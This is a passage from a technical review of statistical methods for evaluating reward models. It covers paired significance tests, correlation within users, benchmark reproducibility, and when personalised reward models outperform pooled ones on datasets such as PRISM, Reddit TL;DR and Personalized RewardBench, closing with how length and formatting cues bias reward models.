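If the models were equally good, a *z* at least this far from zero would occur about 5% of the time. This is McNemar's test, which *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses to compare models on the same items.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives a more general version, which also works for scores other than right and wrong. It divides the standard deviation of the per-item differences between the two models' scores by √N to get the standard error of the gap, which is 2.0 points in the example. An unpaired calculation, which combines the two models' separate standard errors as √(SE_A² + SE_B²), gives 2.9 points and a *z* of only 1.38, so the same data would not show a clear difference between the models.

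Researchers can also resample the data. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* draws 2,000 random samples from the test items, with replacement, and counts how often one judge beats the other. In the example, A would win in about 98% of the samples.

All of these calculations treat the 500 pairs as independent. If they come from about 23 users with 22 pairs each, they probably are not. Suppose A has picked up a liking for short answers. It will then gain on many pairs from users who share this taste and lose on many from users who don't, so the results within each user will be correlated. If the paired differences of the same user have a correlation of ρ, and each user has *m* pairs, the variance of the gap grows by this factor:

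1 + (*m* − 1)ρ = 1 + 21 × 0.05 = 2.05

The *z* falls to 2.0 / √2.05, or 1.4, which raises the probability of a gap this large arising by luck from 5% to about 16%. A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to notice in the data, but it reduces the information in the 500 pairs to that of 244 independent ones.

Collecting more pairs from the same people does not help much. If the rates of agreement stayed the same, *z* would be 1.6 with 44 pairs from each of the 23 users and 2.0 with 22 pairs from each of 46 users.

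An experiment with human volunteers suggests that the correlation can be much larger. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, 28 volunteers each compared 15 personalised responses with ordinary ones from GPT-4o. They preferred the personalised response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. If the 420 choices were independent, the interval would run from about 62.5% to 71.5%. The reported interval is more than twice as wide, probably because the calculation allows for differences between the volunteers. It is still entirely above 50%, but a true win rate of 58% would fit the data.

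The simplest remedy is to resample whole users instead of pairs, which keeps each person's choices together. With only 23 users, even this method is imprecise, and the paper should report the number of both users and pairs tested.

Training is also random, so the same method produces a slightly different model depending on a number called the seed. A paired test on one trained model from each method can show that one model beats the other, even if the methods are equally good. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* accounts for this by training with several seeds and resampling both prompts and seeds, 50,000 times in all.

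### Reward Auditor

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses paired testing to compare a reward model with itself. It tests whether the model becomes less confident in the right answer after a small change to the text, such as adding quotation marks for emphasis or extra spaces around punctuation. Accuracy may not show this drop, because a model whose confidence falls from 95% to 55% still picks the same response.

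For each preference pair, they calculate the model's confidence in the chosen response, σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)), before and after the change. The drop in confidence is Δ. From the drops on all N pairs they calculate two numbers:

*t* = mean(Δ) / (SD(Δ) / √N)

effect size = mean(Δ) / SD(Δ)

Suppose confidence drops by 2 points on average over 500 pairs, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Then *t* is 2.2 and the effect size is 0.1. With 50,000 pairs, *t* would be 22, but the effect size would still be 0.1.

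To find out how unusual a *t* of 2.2 is, Zang and colleagues use a permutation test. If the change in the text made no difference, each Δ would be as likely to be positive as negative. They therefore flip the signs at random, recalculate *t*, and repeat this B times. If *c* of the results are at least as large as the real one, then:

*p* = (*c* + 1) / (B + 1)

With 999 repetitions and 12 such results, *p* is (12 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 1.3%. Adding 1 to both numbers makes the test slightly conservative and prevents a *p* of zero. The researchers report a weakness only if *p* is below a threshold and the effect size exceeds a margin set in advance. The margin matters because almost any difference is statistically significant in a large enough dataset.

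They test ten kinds of change. With ten independent tests at a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%, so they use a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the weaknesses reported. A paper that compares its method with several baselines on several datasets and highlights the significant gains needs a similar correction.

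The sign-flipping test can also compare two different models. It is safer to base that comparison on right and wrong answers than on confidence, because one model may produce more extreme scores than the other. If users supply several pairs each, researchers should flip all of a user's signs together.

### Differences that come from software

A paired test treats each model's answers as fixed, but the answers can change with the settings of the program that runs the model. The maintainers of RewardBench investigated one such case in Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, which concerns the original 2024 benchmark and models of that generation. A user ran one reward model three times on the same test pairs from UltraFeedback, changing only the batch size, the number of texts the program processes at once. The model's accuracy was 0.429 with a batch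 size of one, 0.476 with two and 0.480 with three.

The maintainers found several causes. The program truncated long texts, which could cut off the end marker where it was supposed to read the score. The user had also chosen the wrong chat template, the set of markers that separates the prompt from the response. Some models were also faulty. One gave five identical copies of a text five different scores, from −1.98 to −2.74.

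When the maintainers repeated the runs on 985 prompts, accuracy varied by 4.6 points between batch sizes. Switching off truncation and changing how the program pads short texts reduced this to 1.4 points, and also using the correct template reduced it to 0.9. The accuracy of a stronger model with no known faults still went from 76.4% to 77.6% as the batch size rose from 1 to 20. The maintainers concluded that an error of 1 to 3% is unavoidable in most accuracy results.

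They also suspected that models giving chosen and rejected responses similar scores on average are more sensitive, but their own runs offer little support for this. After the fixes, accuracy varied by about one point for each of three models, although the average margin between chosen and rejected responses was 2.6 for one, 0.8 for another and slightly negative for the third.

Evidence from 2025 suggests smaller errors. Malik and colleagues list RewardBench 2 scores for the same 17 reward models twice, and 12 of the scores differ, by 0.1 to 0.6 points. They don't explain the differences, but separate runs of the same evaluation are the likely cause. These models all come from one team with a well-tested program, so scores copied from different papers could easily differ by more. Anyone relying on a gap of a point or less should run both models with the same program, each with its correct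 template, and check that the gap remains when the batch size changes.

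## When does modelling individual users beat one pooled model?

A personalised reward model can beat a pooled one only where users disagree because of lasting tastes that the model can learn. Researchers can often estimate the largest possible gain before training, and on some popular datasets it is only a few points.

### What a pooled model learns when users disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. For a pooled model, the annotator's identity is hidden context. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model trained on data with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a user prefers a given response to another one.

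The reason lies in the training loss. If every pair of responses is equally common in the data, the scores that minimise the loss satisfy this condition for each response *a*, where the sums run over the other responses *b*:

Σ σ(*r*ₐ − *r*_b) = Σ P(*a* preferred to *b*)

The left side sums the win probabilities that the model predicts for *a*, and the right side sums its win probabilities among the users. A higher score means a higher sum on the left, so the response with the highest sum among users must get the highest score.

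This ranking can go against the majority. Suppose 60% of users rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The pooled model scores B highest and predicts that 58% of users prefer B to A, but only 40% do. Its accuracy over the three pairs is 67%. A model that also ignores who is judging but ranks A first would reach 73%. A personalised method could therefore beat a pooled Bradley-Terry model by several points that a better way of combining the labels would also have gained, without modelling individual users.

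The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model that can give each response any score. Most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, in which case the Borda count favours the one that more users prefer. The theorem matters more when a developer uses the scores to choose among many responses.

A pooled model also loses information about how strongly users feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count averages a response's position in each user's ranking, so a response that a user badly needs counts for little more than one the user mildly likes. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students. The pooled model learns to leave it out, although the few students who need the grant lose far more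 than the others gain.

Even when users disagree, the pooled model ranks responses by their average value to users if deviations from that average are random and follow the same distribution for every response. Sun and colleagues assume similar random scatter in their interpretation of the Bradley-Terry model. Pooling causes problems when the deviations are systematic, as with income in the grant example.

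An experiment in the same paper measured how much pooling reduced accuracy on real labels. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains pairs that annotators judged for helpfulness and pairs that they judged for harmlessness. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness pairs matched 72.6% of held-out helpfulness labels. A model trained on both kinds, without marking which was which, matched 68.2%, even though it had about twice as much data. The hidden context here was the labelling instruction, but pooling two groups of users with different priorities could have the same effect.

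The researchers also propose a way to detect hidden context. Their model predicts a range of possible values for each response instead of one score, which lets them calculate how much of the variation in value comes from differences between responses. The share was 89% for the helpfulness pairs and 77% for the harmlessness pairs, but 53% for the two combined. The test does not require user identities, so a team could run it on a pooled dataset before deciding whether to personalise.

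### The room for a gain

Suppose users fall into two groups, with 70% in one and 30% in the other. The groups agree on 60% of pairs and disagree on 40%. The best pooled model follows the majority whenever they disagree:

| | Agreed pairs (60%) | Disputed pairs (40%) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority users (70%) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Minority users (30%) | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| All users | 100% | 70% | 88% |

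A perfect personalised model would score 100%, 12 points more than the pooled model. With two groups, this maximum gain is the share of disputed pairs multiplied by the minority's share of users, here 0.4 × 0.3. If the groups were equally large, it would be 20 points. If the minority were 5% of users, it would be only 2 points, but the pooled model would still score 60% for those users, so a small average gain can matter a great deal to a few people.

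People's inconsistent choices also reduce how much a personalised model can gain over a pooled one. If everyone in the example followed their own taste only 90% of the time, the best pooled model would score 80.4% and a perfect personalised model 90%, a gap of 9.6 percentage points.

A method rarely achieves the full possible improvement because it has to infer each user's taste. Suppose it has learned what both groups like and only needs to assign each user to the right one. Its accuracy is 60% for users it puts in the wrong group, so if it misassigns 30% of users, its overall accuracy is 88%, the same as the pooled model's. It beats the pooled model only if it assigns more than 70% of users correctly. That is easy if users are perfectly consistent, because a single pair on which the groups disagree reveals a user's group, and seven random pairs include at least one such pair 97% of the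 time. Real users are less consistent, and the method also has to discover what the groups are.

### Gains on three datasets

Dong and colleagues measured disagreement in three datasets, then compared eight approaches on them. The trained models in the table use a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 backbone and each dataset's largest training set.

| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | Reddit TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
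| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs where at least 30% of users oppose the majority | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| Individual users' agreement with the majority vote | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |
| Accuracy of pooled model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Accuracy of individual models | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Accuracy of best personalised model | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| Gain of best personalised model over pooled model | 37 points | 14 points | 4 points |

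Personalised models generally gain more over a pooled model when users disagree more. With the opposed personas of P-SOUPS, the majority vote is nearly useless for predicting any one user, and a pooled model does no better than chance. TL;DR annotators mostly agree, and the best personalised model gains only 4 points. Individual models score 2 points below the pooled model on TL;DR, but they scored 2 points above it in a separate experiment that started from an existing reward model, so neither difference is strong evidence for either approach.

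The share of disputed pairs does not reliably predict the gain from modelling users individually. TL;DR has more strongly disputed pairs than PersonalLLM, but less than a third of the gain. The users in PersonalLLM are reward models, which score the same response the same way every time, so every disagreement between them reflects a stable difference that a method can learn. Some of the disagreement in TL;DR may be careless labelling. The 30% threshold for strong disagreement also differs in practice, because it takes two dissenters among TL;DR's five annotators but three among PersonalLLM's eight simulated users.

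The TL;DR figures suggest that better predictions of what the group prefers could gain more than any model of individual annotators. The majority vote matches individual annotators 81 to 87% of the time, although this is slightly inflated because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. A pooled model that predicted the majority perfectly would therefore leave at most 19 points for personalisation to gain, and probably much less, since people are inconsistent. The actual model scores 64%, at least 17 points below the majority vote.

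Personalisation can only help if users disagree, but disagreement doesn't guarantee a gain. Three of the six personalised approaches stayed close to chance on P-SOUPS, where there was the most room for improvement. One added the user's ID to the prompt (50%), another showed a language model three of the user's earlier choices (48%), and the third, Group Preference Optimization, trained a small network to predict preferences from examples (51%). A tie between a personalised method and a pooled model may therefore mean the method failed, even if the users differ a lot.

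The best method in the comparison learns a vector for each user. It trains on every pair both with that user's vector and with a general one, so that it learns both shared and personal tastes. It needs a lot of data to do this well. With only 1,000 training samples from P-SOUPS, it reached 55%, while individual models reached 74%. With 10,000 samples, it reached 83% and individual models reached 79%.

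Average scores don't show which users benefit from individual models. One of the eight users in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. For this user, the pooled model scored 35%, the method with the highest average score across users scored 57%, and an individual model scored 71%. But individual models did worse than the pooled model for two of the other seven users, by 2 and 5 points, because those users' tastes were close to the majority's and the pooled model had more data to learn them from.

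Dong and colleagues also tested how well methods adapt to a new user of PersonalLLM. The pooled model scored 74%. Training it further on 30, 100 or 300 of the new user's own pairs lowered its accuracy to between 71% and 73%. Group Preference Optimization, which had failed on P-SOUPS, reached 83% with 30 pairs and 85% with 100, as good as an individual model trained on the full dataset. Real people's tastes may be harder to infer from 30 choices.

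### Real chatbot users

The users in two of those datasets are simulated, and TL;DR covers a single narrow task. PersonalRewardBench, which Ryan and colleagues built from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, is closer to ordinary chatbot use. Its filters favour personalisation because they remove many of the pairs on which everyone would agree.

After dropping users with fewer than five pairs, the researchers had 10,092 pairs from Chatbot Arena and 52,580 from PRISM. They then kept only the pairs where GPT-4o-mini judged that reasonable people could disagree about which response is better. This removed requests such as sorting a list of numbers, and left 3,927 pairs from Chatbot Arena and 26,663 from PRISM. The filter was right on 83% of a small set of hand-labelled examples, so some factual questions probably remain.

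The last filter keeps even pairs that split the five LLM judges four to one, though Ryan and colleagues describe the surviving pairs as ones on which the judges disagree strongly. The final benchmark consists of the two sets left after this filter, with 1,338 and 16,705 pairs.

The last filter makes the benchmark especially hard for LLM judges because it removes the pairs that are obvious to them. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the five filtering models, scored only 56.7% as a judge on the remaining Chatbot Arena pairs. Judges may also disagree because the two responses are about equally good, in which case a user's choice is weak evidence of that user's taste.

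The pooled 8-billion-parameter model beat three earlier personalised models by more than 11 points on Chatbot Arena, but it probably had far more training data, which makes the result weaker evidence against personalisation. According to a note to the results table, the pooled model could use the unfiltered data because it does not need earlier choices from each user. This implies that the personalised models trained only on the filtered users, although the paper does not state it outright. Only 23 of the 131 filtered Chatbot Arena users were in the training group. At the average of about ten pairs each, they would provide about 235 pairs, compared with about 23,000 training entries for the pooled model.

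A gap of this kind says almost nothing about whether modelling users helps. The better test is to add personas to the pooled model, since both versions then use the same backbone and the same unfiltered data. Ryan and colleagues ran it with three sizes of Llama:

| | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 69.0% | 68.3% | 71.5% | 61.7% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
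| With personas | 69.0% | 67.3% | 72.2% | 61.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| With personas and examples | 66.6% | 69.7% | 72.2% | 61.2% | 62.7% | 63.4% |

The differences from the pooled model range from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 1.4, all within the margins of error, which are more than 5 points for Chatbot Arena and about 1.7 for PRISM. A real gain of two or three points could easily have gone undetected on Chatbot Arena. The PRISM test is more precise, and the best result there is a gain of half a point.

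Personas probably added so little for two reasons. First, the model had few chances to learn to use them. Most Chatbot Arena users had too little data for a persona, so only 18% of the training entries included one, compared with 59% for PRISM. Second, much of what the personas contained would have suited almost anybody. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they want from a chatbot, and the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to check whether each persona matched this statement. Personas written by the 70-billion-parameter model matched the right participant's statement 56% of the time and a random participant's 46 to 47% of the time.

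Personas helped LLM judges more. Adding personas and examples of the user's earlier choices raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's score from 53.7% to 61.6% on Chatbot Arena and from 52.8% to 55.2% on PRISM, still well below the pooled model on both. The judge had no training on either dataset, so some of its improvement may come from learning what Chatbot Arena users generally prefer. Showing the judge another user's choices instead would separate that effect from personalisation.

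### One prototype or several?

The cleanest comparison keeps the model and the data the same and changes only the number of tastes that the model can represent. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, made such a comparison. Their method assumes that each user has an ideal response, represented as a point in space, and prefers whichever response is closer to it. The user's ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes that all users share:

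ideal point of user *i* = *w*ᵢ₁ *p*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂ *p*₂ + … + *w*ᵢ_K *p*_K

The weights *w* are positive and add up to 1. With only one prototype, every user has the same ideal point, so the model becomes a pooled one.

On Reddit TL;DR, the method scored 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Representing differences between annotators gained at most 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how the data was collected. The annotators followed strict instructions, and the organisers kept only those who agreed sufficiently with the researchers' judgments. This would remove most differences in taste from the data.

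They found even less disagreement in Pick-a-Pic. More than one user had judged 12,487 of the pairs in its training set, and users disagreed on 701 of them, an agreement rate of 94%. If two users judged each of these pairs, the best pooled model would be wrong for one of them on 5.6% of pairs, or 2.8% of judgements, so personalisation could add at most 2.8 points of accuracy.

But the shared pairs may have been unusually easy, or the judgments on them may not have been independent. In the validation and test sets, different users agreed on every one of 2,714 shared pairs, which is suspicious for choices between images. If two people really agreed 94% of the time, the human judges who tried to predict users' choices for Kirstain and colleagues should have scored well above 68%, even allowing for ties.

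The published version of *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect on TL;DR, where the score rises from 60.0% with one prototype to 92.8% with two. It uses a version of the dataset, borrowed from earlier work, in which a rule based on length replaces the annotators' choices. Most of the ten annotators always prefer the longer summary, and the rest always prefer the shorter one. Because the two groups disagree on every pair, the most that modelling them separately could gain over a pooled model is the minority's share of the data. That is about 40 points if the pooled score is any guide, and two prototypes gained 33 of them. This shows that the method can find a strong, consistent split, but not that the real annotators were split. A reader who saw only "Reddit TL;DR" in the results could easily take the rule's preferences for those of the real annotators.

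The published version also casts some doubt on the earlier null result, which came from a small network on top of a frozen language model. Chen and colleagues tested a similar network on the length-based labels, and it scored only 52.9% with two prototypes, even though the split was as clear as possible. Training the language model too raised the score to 90.0%. The network in the 2024 test could therefore have missed real differences between annotators, although it used different frozen representations, which may have been better.

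For Pick-a-Pic, the published version of the method uses a single prototype because the researchers doubted that the labels reflected diverse tastes. It scored 70.0%, against 68.0% for PickScore, on test pairs that neither model had been trained on. This gain cannot come from personalisation, because every user had the same ideal point. When the researchers added coloured filters to some images and simulated one group of users who preferred blue tones and another who preferred red, the personalised version scored 95.2% and a pooled model 75.4%.

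### Positive results with new users

The best direct evidence that people like personalised responses comes from PReF, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. It treats each user's reward as a weighted sum of a few reward functions that all users share, so a new user's answers only have to determine the weights. The 28 volunteers mentioned earlier preferred its responses to ordinary ones from GPT-4o 67% of the time. This result doesn't show how much of the improvement depended on knowing the individual, because PReF was compared with ordinary GPT-4o rather than a pooled reward model. Choosing responses with a pooled model might also have pleased the volunteers more than GPT-4o's ordinary responses did.

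P-GenRM, by Zhang and colleagues, addresses two weaknesses they see in earlier personalised models. These models reduce a person's preferences to a small, fixed set of principles, although preferences vary with the situation, and they generalise poorly to new users who have given little feedback. If a model assumes one fixed taste per user, the choices of someone who wants brevity only while driving will seem inconsistent. But if the prompt mentions the situation, a pooled model can learn the same pattern without data on who is asking, so a fair comparison should include the situation in the pooled model's input too.

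Even explicit information about a person may add little. The PRISM participants' own instructions improved o3's accuracy by only 1.8 points. How much modelling individual users could improve accuracy on PRISM is unknown. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people hardly ever judged the same pair of responses, and nobody can directly count how often they disagree.

Methods that share reward functions or prototypes between users are promising because they need less data from each person. Chen and colleagues analysed a simplified, linear version of their model with N users, *m* pairs per user, K prototypes and D numbers to describe each response. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the model's extra error compared with the best possible version of itself is at most:

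√((D² + KD + KN) / (N*m*))

The D² term comes from learning how to compare responses, which all users share. Once there are more than about D² users, the term becomes negligible and the bound shrinks to √(K/*m*). Without prototypes it would be √(D/*m*). With two prototypes and 768 numbers per response, a common size for text representations, each user would need to supply several hundred times fewer pairs for the same bound.

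But D² is then about 590,000, far more than the number of users in any of the datasets above. With 1,500 users and 22 pairs each, roughly the scale of PRISM, the bound is above 4. The error it limits cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at that scale. In practice, methods need much less data than such worst-case bounds suggest, because a pretrained backbone already represents much of what makes responses differ. On the length-based TL;DR labels, the model trained on ten annotators and then predicted new annotators' choices with 91.6% accuracy, given ten pairs from each.

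A similar bound for new users has a part that shrinks only with more training users, not with more pairs from the same users. A dataset like TL;DR, which has thousands of labels from each of a few annotators, is therefore good for training individual models but poor for learning how people in general differ.

For any personalisation method, researchers can test whether a gain depends on information about the user by giving the model another user's identity or earlier choices at test time. In the example with a 70 to 30 split, giving each user the profile of a randomly chosen one would lower a perfect personalised model's accuracy from 100% to 83%, below the pooled model's 88%. If accuracy hardly changes after the swap, the model's lead over the pooled model must come from something other than user information.

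## What does a comparison with a strong off-the-shelf model show?

A personalised reward model may not be worth using even if it makes good use of information about its users, because a strong off-the-shelf model may predict those users' choices better without any information about them.

A comparison between a new reward model and a strong off-the-shelf one is hard to interpret because the two usually differ in many ways. The off-the-shelf model often has a larger backbone and far more training pairs. The new model has often been trained on the same kind of data as the test set, and it may also receive a user profile that the baseline doesn't.

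A weaker model given more information can nearly match a much stronger one. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on 1,331 pairs of responses to Chinese legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 picked the better response 86.9% of the time, while Qwen3-14B, a much smaller open model, did so 77.8% of the time. With a reference answer added to the prompt, Qwen3-14B reached 86.1%. A paper that gave the reference answer only to its own small model could therefore report a near tie with Claude Opus.

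### Trained reward models and LLM judges

In 2025, the best trained reward model beat the best general-purpose judge on RewardBench 2. The table gives the results Malik and colleagues published that year. LMUnit is a language model that its developer trained specifically for evaluation. The two general-purpose judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, now have much stronger successors.

| | Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | LMUnit, Qwen 72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
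|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6% | 87.2% | 75.5% | 82.7% |
| Precise instructions | 66.3% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 41.9% |
| Maths | 77.6% | 72.7% | 89.8% | 74.9% |
| Safety | 96.7% | 91.3% | 88.1% | 89.5% |
| Focus | 98.4% | 96.8% | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 76.5% |

The Skywork model's lead over Gemini comes entirely from safety and focus. Across the other four domains, the two models average 77.4% and 77.1%. Both safety and focus may favour the Skywork model for reasons unrelated to its general quality. On safety, Malik and colleagues note that the companies' filters may have blocked some requests to their judges. On focus, training data makes a large difference. The same Llama backbone scored 92.3% when trained on an earlier Skywork dataset and 76.2% when trained on a different preference dataset. On factuality, the Skywork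 data gave the lower score, 62.5% against 75.4%.

The order changed on the legal tasks, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81.1% and the same Skywork model scored 70.9%. Another Skywork model, built on Qwen3-8B instead of Llama, scored 78.1%, although it does worse than the Llama version on RewardBench 2. The backbones showed a similar gap before any reward model training. Used as judges, Qwen3-8B scored 75.7% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.4%. Skywork's training therefore added only about two to four points on the legal tasks.

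Newer judges did even better on the legal tasks, with GPT-5.5 at 83.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 86.9%. But a proprietary language model graded many of the candidate responses before people checked the pairs, which may favour judges that grade by similar standards. Researchers should choose an off-the-shelf baseline by its performance on tasks like their own, since the top model on a general benchmark may be weak on other tasks.

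### Personalized RewardBench

The best model in *Personalized RewardBench* was Google's Gemini-3-Flash, which reached 75.9% in one domain without seeing any user profiles. Five models that the researchers fine-tuned for personalisation scored between 48.8% and 67.6%. These results seem to show that knowledge of the user matters less than general ability, but the way the researchers built the pairs and trained the five models suggests other explanations.

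The benchmark starts from 2,830 questions that people posted online, one per user, together with each user's earlier posts. Each question has a rubric of about five aspects that the user wants the response to cover. Gemini-3-Flash wrote both responses in each pair, in at most 100 words. Both prompts included the question and ten relevant earlier posts, but the prompt for the chosen response listed the rubric's aspects as ones the user expects, while the prompt for the rejected response listed them as ones to avoid.

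One user asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The rubric includes communication with the supervisor. The chosen response recommends an open conversation and suggests proposing a change of method. The rejected response advises the user to move the research towards more interesting topics. It never says whether to tell the supervisor, and a reader can see this without a user profile.

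Five annotators rated every response from 1 to 5. On coverage of the rubric, chosen responses averaged 4.84 to 4.93 and rejected ones 1.44 to 1.49, as intended. But chosen responses also scored higher on factuality, relevance and helpfulness in all three domains:

| Mean helpfulness rating | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses | 4.89 | 4.95 | 4.97 |
| Rejected responses | 4.39 | 4.55 | 4.30 |

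The paper describes both sets as consistently high in quality, which is true, but a small difference in average ratings can separate many pairs. Suppose every rating were a 4 or a 5, and a judge always picked the more helpful response and guessed when the ratings were equal. Then:

accuracy = 50% + ½ × (mean chosen rating − mean rejected rating)

This gives 75% for Arts, 70% for Lifestyle and 84% for Society. Gemini-3-Flash scored 72%, 76% and 76%, so the difference in helpfulness could explain most or all of Gemini's success. The calculation overstates the effect if some rejected responses got very low ratings, because the gap would then come from fewer pairs. Annotators may also have rated a response less helpful because it ignored what the user wanted, in which case part of the gap reflects personal taste.

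Here are the main results, together with some of the paper's checks:

| | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash as judge | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| InternLM2 reward model, 7B | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| Five fine-tuned models, Llama 8B | 48.8–60.0% | 49.3–67.3% | 51.5–67.6% |
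| Fine-tuned Bradley-Terry model, Llama 3B | 69.0% | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| Classifier using only function words | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash given the rubric | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

The paper attributes the success of models without profiles to an overlap between personal rubrics and general standards, such as clear structure and practical advice. This fits the PhD example. It also attributes the gap of more than 20 points between these models and Gemini with the rubric to truly personal preferences. That goes too far, because Gemini received the same rubric when it wrote the responses, so a judge that has it only needs to check which response followed it. The near-perfect scores show that the labels are consistent, but not that anyone could work out the rubric from a user's earlier posts.

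Gemini-3-Flash may also have an advantage as a judge because it wrote the pairs, a possibility the paper does not discuss. The chosen response may be closer to what Gemini would have written without instructions about the rubric, which may lead it to rate that response higher. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own backbone or its relatives, but a general preference of this kind would not help Gemini here, since it wrote both responses.

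The low scores of the fine-tuned models are weak evidence against personalisation. The researchers trained them on the small filtered Chatbot Arena set and tested them on a different kind of question. They also had to change methods that rely on several choices per user, because the benchmark has one question per user. PAL, for example, normally learns each user's mix of prototypes from that user's choices, but here a small network had to predict the mix from the user's five latest posts. PAL's accuracy was close to chance.

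A plain Bradley-Terry model built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 10 to 14 points higher than one built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and about the same as strong off-the-shelf models. The paper concludes that personalisation depends less on scale than on how efficiently a model learns from data. It seems at least as likely that the larger model did worse because its training settings were unsuitable.

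Adding profiles raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points across the five methods and three domains with the larger backbone, and lowered it by 1.3 points with the smaller one. Even this comparison is unclear, because the main text says that the runs without profiles withheld them, but the appendix says that the Bradley-Terry version still received some user context and lacked only a summary of the user.

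The researchers also ran three checks for stylistic shortcuts. They measured word overlap and found that the two responses in a pair are fairly similar, but chosen responses share more words with the rubric. They also trained two simple classifiers on style alone, one using only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "but", and the other using features such as length and punctuation. Neither exceeded 65%, and the paper concludes that style cannot reliably separate the responses.

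But the classifiers' 65% accuracy is well above chance. In Arts, a classifier that counts function words beat all five fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models. The classifiers had the advantage of training on part of the benchmark, so their results show how much a model can gain from the target data without learning anything about users. If they labelled one response at a time, as the description suggests, they would be more accurate when comparing two. If their scores are independent and normally distributed, 65% accuracy on single responses corresponds to about 71% on pairs, which is close to the accuracy of the off-the-shelf models.

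In the third, more reassuring check, a language model reworded every response while keeping its meaning, and the accuracy of six off-the-shelf reward models changed by at most 2.1 points. Their accuracy therefore depends little on exact wording, but the check doesn't test whether it depends on the choice of topics, which rewording leaves unchanged. In the table for this check, the Skywork 8B model averages 62.0% on the original responses, 6.5 points below its average in the main results. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is larger than most gaps between the off-the-shelf models.

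### Length, formatting and tone

A surface cue is a feature of a response, such as its length, that helps predict a label without making the response better. Annotators may prefer longer responses because these tend to contain more information. A reward model can then learn to favour length even when the extra text adds nothing. The same can happen with headings and bullet points, a confident tone, or agreement with a user who is wrong.

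RM-Bench, which Liu and colleagues published in 2024, measures how much such cues affect a reward model. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. This gives nine pairs per prompt. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the "easy" pairs, the styles match in the "normal" pairs, and the incorrect response has the more elaborate style in the "hard" pairs. A model that always chose the more elaborate response would score 100% on the easy pairs, 50% on the normal pairs by guessing, and 0% on the hard pairs.

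Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, tried to remove several cues at once. Their method is called PRISM but has nothing to do with the dataset of that name. For each pair, it minimises:

−log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected) − λ₁*K*) + λ₂ Σ corr(*r*, cue)²

*K* measures how similar the two responses are in length, vocabulary and other cues. Subtracting *K* means the rewards must differ more when the cues cannot explain the choice. The last term, calculated over a batch of responses, penalises any correlation between rewards and cues.

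The first change is small in practice because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1. With a reward difference of 1, *K* = 1 and λ₁ = 0.06, the pair affects training only about 4% more strongly than usual. The cues also include a language model's ratings of creativity and helpfulness. Removing the influence of helpfulness could make a reward model worse, since helpfulness is much of what it should measure.

Ye and colleagues found almost no correlation between the corrected model's scores and length, tone or flattery, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model's scores correlated strongly with length. Accuracy on RM-Bench tells a different story:

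| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap between easy and hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 points |
| URM, Llama 8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% | 31.0 points |
| Corrected model, Llama 8B | 90.6% | 76.3% | 46.9% | 43.7 points |

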